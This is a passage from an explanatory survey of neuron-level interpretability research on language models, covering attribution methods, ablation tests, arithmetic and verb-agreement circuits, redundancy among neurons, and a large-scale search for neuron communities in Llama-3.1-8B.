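$$\mathrm{IG}(v) = (v - v') \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v' + \frac{i}{n}(v - v')}$$

In these experiments n was 10, so each score required ten backward passes through the network. The results can also be noisy in deep models.

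The replacement, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant computed from the prompt. For example, SiLU turns −1 into −0.27. Its gradient there is 0.07, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives −0.07, about a quarter of the real output. RelP treats SiLU as multiplication by 0.27, which gives the full −0.27. Integrated gradients would also approach −0.27, but only by averaging gradients at many points. RelP likewise fixes the scaling factor in normalization and the weights in attention.

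A gated MLP needs one more correction because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP halves the gradients so that the total is 6. These simplifications affect only the ranking, and Arora and colleagues run the ablation tests on the original model.

### Results on verb agreement

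The main tests used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence. The simplest were openings such as "The parents". Others put a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or used a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the sets on 40 new pairs.

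With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons (about 0.04%) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. This was about as good as the learned features.

The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because the study counts a neuron separately at each token position. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the noun before the verb.

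However, the 200 neurons don't produce the verb on their own. The test measures the difference between two verb forms, so a neuron that raises both equally has no effect on the result, and attention keeps running during the test. The paper's method section describes mean ablation, but an appendix refers to counterfactual values, so it is unclear which the main test used. The choice doesn't seem to change the ordering of the different kinds of unit, since MLP activations also gave the smallest circuits in separate tests with zero and mean ablation, where the ranking used no counterfactual sentences.

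Arora and colleagues checked the result on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and performed about as well as learned features.

Some of the neurons have roles that make sense for the task. At the subject, middle-layer neurons respond to plural nouns, one of them in several languages. Just before the verb, neurons in the last few layers respond to the verb's grammatical number. The automatic descriptions of other neurons in the same circuit mention train stations and production processes in the chemical industry. Either those descriptions are poor or the neurons also have other roles.

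A small set of neurons may still form a complicated circuit. Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons, ranked the connections between them, and removed the weakest. They had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

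A question like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found features for both steps in one of the company's models. Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions to look for neurons that perform the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

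Scaling the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron helps with the second step.

The evidence for the six groups is weaker because the researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 by hand and picked the multiplier for each group separately. Multiplying an activation by −4 also pushes the model much further from its normal state than ablation does. And changing an answer doesn't show that the 23 neurons could produce it without the other 234.

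The best evidence that neurons make circuits as small as learned features do therefore comes from four kinds of short sentence and three models. The Dallas example and further case studies on addition, antonyms in several languages and what a model infers about its user show that neuron circuits can be interpretable, but they don't repeat the size comparison. Neurons have one general advantage, which is that a circuit of neurons uses the model's own activations. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs those activations imperfectly, so a circuit of its features leaves an unexplained error.

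### Neurons that do arithmetic

Arithmetic suits ablation because each question has one right answer and researchers can generate thousands of them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, the answer becomes readable from the last token at layer 16. For each of the four operations, 200 neurons in each later layer, about 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness, a total of 3,200 neurons over 16 layers. About 45% of each operation's important neurons were important only for that operation.

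A program matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to one operand within a range. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model combines many rough rules, a "bag of heuristics", instead of following one general method. For 226 − 68, each matching neuron raises the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

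Their measure of faithfulness is less strict than accuracy because it uses the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has the highest logit, 20, this ratio is 0.95. If the ratio is 0.5 when everything is ablated, faithfulness is 0.9 even though the model gives the wrong answer. Ablated neurons were set to their means over arithmetic prompts, so the 200 neurons kept per layer don't need to include those that detect a sum or predict that a number comes next.

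### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a much smaller set of neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model seems to answer the month question by first adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converting 14 to February.

To find the neurons that do the addition, Feucht and colleagues first looked for directions in the model's vectors that carry the result. They tested these by copying the part of the vector along those directions from one prompt to another and checking that the answer changed as expected. They then scored each MLP neuron in layer 18 by

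$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R\,d \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

where d is the neuron's row of W_out and R projects it onto those directions. A score of 1 means that the neuron's output lies entirely along them. For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. This is 0.2% of the layer. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent after different changes to layer 18.

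| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 days ahead | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| Months, 1–12 ahead | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 |
| Months, 13–24 ahead | 64.9 | 70.8 | 23.6 | 16.3 |
| Hours, 1–24 ahead | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 |
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 |

Setting the other 14,308 neurons in the layer to zero did much less damage than setting these 28 to zero, and it raised accuracy for months more than a year ahead. The last column again shows that the replacement value matters. The 28 neurons' activations take both positive and negative values, so zero is neutral, whereas reversing the sign supports wrong answers.

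Each neuron is active at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 jointly favour even numbers, and those with period 10 favour numbers that end in 2. When Feucht and colleagues set only the two neurons with period 2 to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. This specific error is stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy would be, because it follows from the role they had assigned to the neurons.

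The 28 neurons still rely on attention and the other 31 layers, and they were not enough for every wording. On a question about a flight arriving in a given number of hours, accuracy was 39.5% without changes, 20.3% with only the 28 kept in their layer and 23.0% with the 28 set to zero, so removing the rest of the layer lowered accuracy slightly more than removing the 28. Most of the errors with only the 28 kept were on sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excludes some useful neurons with long periods.

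Nikankin et al. and Feucht et al. explain similar neurons differently. A neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 2 could be one of many separate heuristics, as Nikankin et al. argue, or part of a system that works out the sum for several periods at once, as Feucht et al. argue. Ablating it would lower accuracy in either case. Feucht et al. support their account by showing that neurons with the same period combine to point to the right result for that period.

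### Symbols, word problems and code

Neurons that a model needs to solve "3 + 5 =" may not matter when the same sum is a word problem about apples. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. The format affected the models' accuracy. For example, Llama-3-8B got 97% of the multiplication problems right in code, 75% as equations and 65% as word problems.

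They ranked the neurons separately for each format and took those near the top in all three. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to a format. Keeping only roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons in each of the later layers preserved almost all of the faithfulness for addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more. Ablating the shared neurons did far more damage than ablating the same number of random ones.

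Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. The same method corrected 80–85% of the multiplication errors, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures happen because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit.

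The experiment shows that the model can use the copied activations in either format. It is weaker evidence about why the model originally failed, because many of these neurons directly raise the logit of the answer. Copying their activations may just transfer the right answer from the other run, regardless of which neurons the model would normally use.

The neurons' roles also varied more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The table shows the proportion of shared neurons in Llama-3-8B that matched the same types of rule in all three formats.

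| Operation | Same types in all three formats |
|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% |
| Division | 24.8% |
| Average | 30.6% |

This test is strict because a neuron can match several types of rule. A neuron that matches two types in equations and code but only one of them in word problems fails. The Jaccard similarity of its three lists of rule types, which gives credit for partial overlap, would be 0.5. The actual average was 0.64, well above chance. The shared neurons seem to have related roles in the three formats, but most don't have exactly the same ones.

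### Models trained to have small circuits

All of these studies search for small circuits in models not trained to have them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model down to the part it needs for a simple task.

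Such a circuit is easier to follow because it has few connections as well as few neurons. By contrast, the agreement circuit in Llama needed about 100,000 connections between 1,000 neurons or fewer. However, sparser weights make a model of a given size less capable, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to scale their models up while keeping them interpretable. Their results show that training can produce small, readable circuits, but not that an ordinary model uses the same ones.

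### When other neurons take over

Removing a neuron can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. Suppose neuron A adds its activation of 5 to the correct answer's logit. A later neuron B adds 5 minus A's activation, so B is normally at zero. If a researcher sets A to zero, B rises to 5 and the logit stays the same. Setting only B to zero changes nothing either. Testing one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that the model needs neither, although setting both to zero lowers the logit by 5. B would also look dead in a survey of activations.

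Compensation does happen with larger parts of a model. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer could compensate. They named this the Hydra effect.

One remedy is to hold all later layers at their original activations while ablating A. This isolates A's direct contribution of 5, but it overstates how much the final answer depends on A. Ablating neurons together avoids this overstatement, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons to test.

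A neuron can also be dispensable even if no later neuron compensates for its removal. When Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero, accuracy on the matching prompts fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. One reason it didn't fall further is that several other heuristics already supported the right answer. Some of the ablated neurons also failed to respond to prompts that fit their rule, so removing them made no difference on those prompts.

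They then ablated neurons from several matching heuristics at once. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested. The model therefore depended on the heuristics jointly more than the small effect of removing one had suggested.

### Damage to other behaviour

A fall in accuracy may mean that the removed neurons do something specific to the task, or that removing them damages the model in general. Comparing the result with the removal of random neurons helps only partly, because removing neurons that matter for every kind of text would also do more damage than removing random ones.

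A better check is to measure behaviour that the removal should not affect. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing a heuristic hurt performance more, on average, on prompts that fit its rule than on other arithmetic prompts. Naganna and colleagues report that earlier studies found ablating arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unharmed.

Polysemantic neurons make this kind of selectivity hard to achieve. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes ablating a neuron only when its activation is typical of the target class:

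$$h \to 0 \quad \text{if} \quad \mu - 2.5\sigma \le h \le \mu + 2.5\sigma$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation h on that class. Suppose the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the method removes values between 1 and 3. If another class has a mean of 4 and the same spread, nearly all of its activations survive. If its mean is 3, about half of them disappear.

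The experiments masked 50% of the output dimensions of the next-to-last layer in BERT and GPT-2, and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The aim was to stop the model from recognizing one class of text without affecting the others. AG News contains news stories on four topics, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry. Each cell gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on the target class and then on the others. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

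| Model and dataset | Whole neurons masked | Ranges masked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 27.1 / −1.2 | 26.1 / −1.3 |
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 / 15.5 | 84.9 / 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 / 15.4 | 78.2 / 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG News | 93.4 / 66.0 | 93.5 / 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBpedia | 99.2 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 66.3 |

Masking ranges did about as much damage to the target class and usually less to the others. The benefit was clearest in GPT-2 on DBpedia. In Llama, however, the other classes still lost 48 to 66 points, so the method was far from selective. Llama was not fine-tuned for the tasks, unlike BERT and GPT-2, and its activations for different classes may overlap more.

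Even in GPT-2, there are some failures that don't show up in the averages. For one of the four news topics, masking ranges lowered accuracy on the other topics by 8.0 points, compared with 2.4 for masking whole neurons. It also lowered the model's average probability for the right answer on those topics by 51 points, compared with 4. Masking only part of a neuron's range can therefore do more harm than removing the neuron, perhaps because the next layer receives a combination of values that never occurred in training.

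These sets are also much larger than the others in this section. Masking a third or half of a layer will probably affect many classes, whatever the method. A more informative test would apply range masking to a small set, such as the 28 addition neurons, and measure the effect on unrelated tasks.

### Several sets can pass the same test

More than one minimal set can pass the same ablation test, as in the four-neuron example. Suppose neurons A, B and C each add 3 to the right answer's logit, and the model needs a total of 6 to answer correctly. Then {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are all minimal sets, and no neuron belongs to all three.

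In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have more than one interpretation. The number of alternatives in a large language model is unknown.

Neurons and learned features did about equally well in the agreement experiments by Arora and colleagues, so the ablation test gives no reason to prefer either as the unit of analysis.

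Completeness rules out some alternatives. In the example with A, B and C, ablating {A, B} leaves a logit of only 3, so C can't produce the right answer alone. If there were four such neurons, C and D would add up to 6 and the model would still answer correctly, which would reveal that {A, B} is not the only sufficient set. As with probes, repeating the search on different prompts would show which neurons appear in nearly every set. Those neurons are the best candidates for a specific role.

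## Small neuron groups tested across millions of prompts

In the studies of verb agreement and arithmetic, researchers chose a task first and then looked for the neurons responsible for it. This approach can find groups only for tasks that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't show how much of a model's ordinary processing depends on such groups. Shilov and colleagues instead used ordinary text to find groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, then worked out what each group does. They call these groups communities and the method neuron community discovery.

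### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

The model was Llama-3.1-8B. Half of the ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about maths. About 500,000 more came from narrower sources, such as code, quiz questions and texts in other languages. Each prompt was an excerpt that stopped partway through, and the model had to predict the next token.

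For every prompt, Shilov and colleagues scored the MLP neurons at the final token by multiplying activation by gradient, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where the scores were spread across more neurons. As a check, they looked for the known addition neurons in layer 18. The 40 top-ranked neurons included 61% of those addition neurons for plain sums and 93% of the relevant ones for questions about weekdays.

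The next step was a graph that links neurons if they rank highly on the same prompts unusually often. For neurons i and j,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} - \mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

where n_ij is the number of prompts on which both rank highly, and μ_ij and σ_ij are the mean and standard deviation expected by chance. Suppose each neuron ranks highly on 1% of ten million prompts. Chance alone would bring them together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32, so 2,000 shared prompts would give a z-score of about 32. Without this correction, neurons that matter on many prompts would seem to belong with everything. Shilov and colleagues linked two neurons if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8.

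An algorithm called Leiden then divided the graph into groups. It looks for the division with the highest value of

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[W_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

where W_c is the sum of the z-scores between the neurons in group c, n_c is the number of neurons in the group, and γ is a setting called the resolution. A group of four neurons has six pairs. If their average z-score is 100, the group adds 6 × (100 − 64) = 216 to the total at a resolution of 64. At a resolution of 128 it would lower the total by 168, so the algorithm would split it up.

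Higher resolutions therefore give smaller groups with stronger links. Shilov and colleagues pooled the results of six resolutions from 32 to 1,024, because a resolution that suits one behaviour can miss another. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked highly on more than 20% of prompts.

### Three tests for each group

Neurons that often matter on the same prompts may not do anything useful as a group. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the groups on nearly nine million new prompts. Let p be the model's normal probabilities for the next token, S a set of layers, and C the group's neurons in those layers. A group explains a prompt if it meets three conditions:

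$$\begin{aligned}
\text{group necessity:}\quad & D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p^{-C}) \ge 0.7\\
\text{layer necessity:}\quad & D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p^{-S}) \ge 0.7\\
\text{sufficiency:}\quad & D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel p^{C|S}) \le 0.2
\end{aligned}$$

The model gives the probabilities p^−C with the group set to zero, p^−S with all the MLP neurons in S set to zero, and p^C|S with only the MLP neurons in S outside the group set to zero. The always-on neurons stay active in p^−S and p^C|S. If the model is normally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, while 0.2 means it is still about 82%.

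A group can pass on only some of its layers. Shilov and colleagues tested every unbroken run in the group's list of layers, which makes 21 runs for a group spread over six layers. The group passed if it met all three conditions on the same run.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with "an". This shows that the group is specific to "an", but not that it works on most prompts ending with "an". To test that, Shilov and colleagues randomly sampled 8,000 such prompts without checking whether the group passed the tests on them. They focused on six of the group's neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. These layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are always on. The right-hand column below gives the average change in the probability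 of the model's top choice. That probability was normally 0.57.

| Neurons set to zero | Median KL divergence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All in the six layers except the always-on four | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All in the six layers except the six and the always-on four | 0.053 | 0.08 |

After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the group, the top prediction becomes "crucial", which means much the same but doesn't fit after "an". The group therefore seems to control the form of the next word, while other parts of the model supply its meaning.

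Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing them along with nearly everything else in their layers. One possible reason is that some of the other neurons raise the probability of words that don't fit, and the six normally outweigh them. Removing the six hardly changed the model's predictions for some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase as a whole.

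Setting six random neurons to zero made almost no difference, but this is a weak baseline because most of the 86,016 neurons have little effect on any one prediction. The sufficiency result is more convincing, because ten neurons, including the always-on ones, reproduced nearly all of the effect that these six layers' MLPs normally have at that token.

### A necessary group without necessary members

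Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They held every other MLP neuron in the six layers at zero, except the four always-on neurons, so none of the zeroed neurons could make up for a missing member. The table gives the mean KL divergence and identifies each neuron by its layer.

| Group neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
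| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. No single neuron is necessary, even though the group is. The group also isn't minimal, because the neurons in layers 5 and 14 do almost as well as all six. The search selects neurons for their combined effect and does not minimize the size of the group.

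Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". It can arise even if removing one neuron does not change the activations of the others. Suppose six neurons each add 2 to the logits of words starting with a vowel, and that without them, vowel and consonant words would be equally likely. With all six, the probability of a consonant word is 0.0006%, and with five it is 0.0045%, so removing one neuron has no visible effect. With one neuron left it is 12%, and with none it is 50%. The probabilities barely change until most of the neurons are removed, even though each neuron contributes the same amount.

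Other groups depend on a single member. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the model normally repeats "Delta", but without the group it continues with "location". Removing one of the seven, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A researcher who knows only that a group is necessary can't tell which of these two patterns it follows.

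Groups in other models show similar redundancy. In a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how many neurons such a change requires. The experiment used three smaller models and two-step questions that lead from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar.

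For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. The answer counted as changed if the model then preferred the intermediate name to the right answer. Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

| Model | Questions changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that was enough | Questions with two separate subsets |
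|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 neurons, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

The right-hand column covers cases where two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. These cases were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects, measured in logits, were mostly additive, as in the made-up six-neuron example.

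However, replacing the same neurons' activations with values from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Part of the effect therefore comes from general disruption rather than from changing information about Simba.

Another of Yavuz's experiments raises the question of whether setting neurons to zero shows what information they carry. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so they supported the answer without carrying information about any particular city.

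Shilov and colleagues avoid some of this problem by setting aside the always-on neurons. The "an" group also passes the tests almost only after "an", so it is not a constant signal required for all text. It is less clear whether the copying group's neurons carry the name itself or only a general signal to copy something. Replacing their activations with values from a prompt where the model copies a different name would help distinguish the two.

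### How many prompts the groups explain

Prompt coverage, the share of new prompts that at least one group explains, falls as the requirements become stricter.

| Layers explained by one group | Largest group allowed | Prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

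When a group explains a prompt, it usually explains several layers together (8.7% out of 10.3%). Coverage is also very uneven. At a resolution of 256, ten groups explain about 1.5% of all prompts, while the thousands of groups at that resolution together explain only 5.7%.

"Explained" has a limited meaning here, because Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero only at the final token and only in the layers under test. A group that passes in one layer accounts for what that layer's MLP contributes to the next token, which may be a small part of the model's computation. For the other 89.7% of prompts, no group in the collection passed in even one layer.

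Some groups could pass by chance, because there are thousands of them and each has many runs of layers to try. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts and the real groups explained 9.9%. About two-thirds of the coverage therefore seems to depend on which neurons are grouped together. A shuffled group may pass because it still contains one neuron that is sufficient on its own. Chance is less likely to explain coverage of four or twelve layers, because a shuffled group would have to pass in all of them at once.

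The same experiment compared ways of choosing the neurons in the first place.

| Ranking of neurons | Prompt coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |

Groups of the most active neurons explained slightly fewer prompts than the shuffled groups, whose members still came from a ranking of neurons by their estimated effect on the prediction. This matters for neuron coverage because it counts neurons by how active they are.

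### What the groups do

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort 5,281 groups by function. They gave it up to 100 prompts for each group, with the studied model's predictions before and after the group was removed. The table gives each type's share of the groups and of the prompts the groups explain.

| Function | Groups | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
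| Holding back a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The labels are only a rough guide, because automatic descriptions of neurons often contain errors, but they suggest that the groups mostly handle small, frequent choices. Grammar groups are rare, but each applies to many prompts. Retrieval and computation cover less than 0.2% of all prompts in the test, since the groups in this table explain at most 5.7%.

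Some groups in that category still do fairly complex work. One has 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 and supports multiplication. It helps the model complete the factorization of 799 as 17 × 47, and without it the model answers 43. The group also takes part in converting kilometres to miles.

Facts may rarely appear because they involve too many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. A neuron can also contribute to several facts. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, one neuron in layer 28 supports the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper.

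Shilov and colleagues speculate that a small group of neurons specialises in a task during training when the task is common and needs an exact answer, such as closing a bracket. They didn't test this, and they note that common behaviours are also easier to find with their method.

### Why 10.3% is not an upper limit

The method can miss a real group. The ten million prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, the attribution scores may overlook some of its neurons, or the clustering may split its neurons across groups. At each resolution, Leiden assigns every neuron to one group, so a neuron that takes part in two behaviours can be missing from the group for one of them. Pooling the six resolutions only partly solves this. Adding eight more resolutions raised coverage by 0.1 percentage points, so any large gain would probably require a different method or different data.

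The method also can't find groups that work across several tokens. For "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they occur, while others produce the sum at the equals sign. The search covers only the neurons at the equals sign.

The figure depends on choices such as the limit of 128 neurons, the two KL thresholds and the mixture of texts. Three-quarters of the main prompts came from educational web pages and Wikipedia, so coverage could differ for conversations or novels.

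### Sparse activity in a Qwen model

Another approach is to keep only the strongest activations on each token, whichever neurons they belong to, and see how well the model still works. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2.00, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The team works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that also employs most of the researchers behind the Llama study.

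This result covers all the text in the test rather than a tenth of the prompts, but it is a weaker form of neuron reduction. The 7.8% of neurons that remain can differ for every token, so the model may still need nearly all of its neurons over a whole corpus. The experiment also doesn't identify groups of neurons that repeatedly perform the same function.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains that the remaining 7.8% amounts to 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, and that the shared expert, which runs on every token, stayed intact. The post then repeats the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Models without experts needed a much larger share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. The largest model nevertheless needed about twenty times as many neurons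 per token as the smallest, because it has so many more. Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether one counts the share of neurons or the number.

Tigges and colleagues also examined what individual neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes", or kinds of computation. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. So a neuron that responds to several kinds of text can still have one main role, although some neurons in the study were genuinely polysemantic.

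AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because the comparison text is random. If a neuron responds only to "Colorado", a broad description such as "US states" would score nearly as well as the exact one.

A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation token by token and put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This test gives better evidence for a description than a correlation with the neuron's activations does, because it measures how well the model performs with the predicted values.
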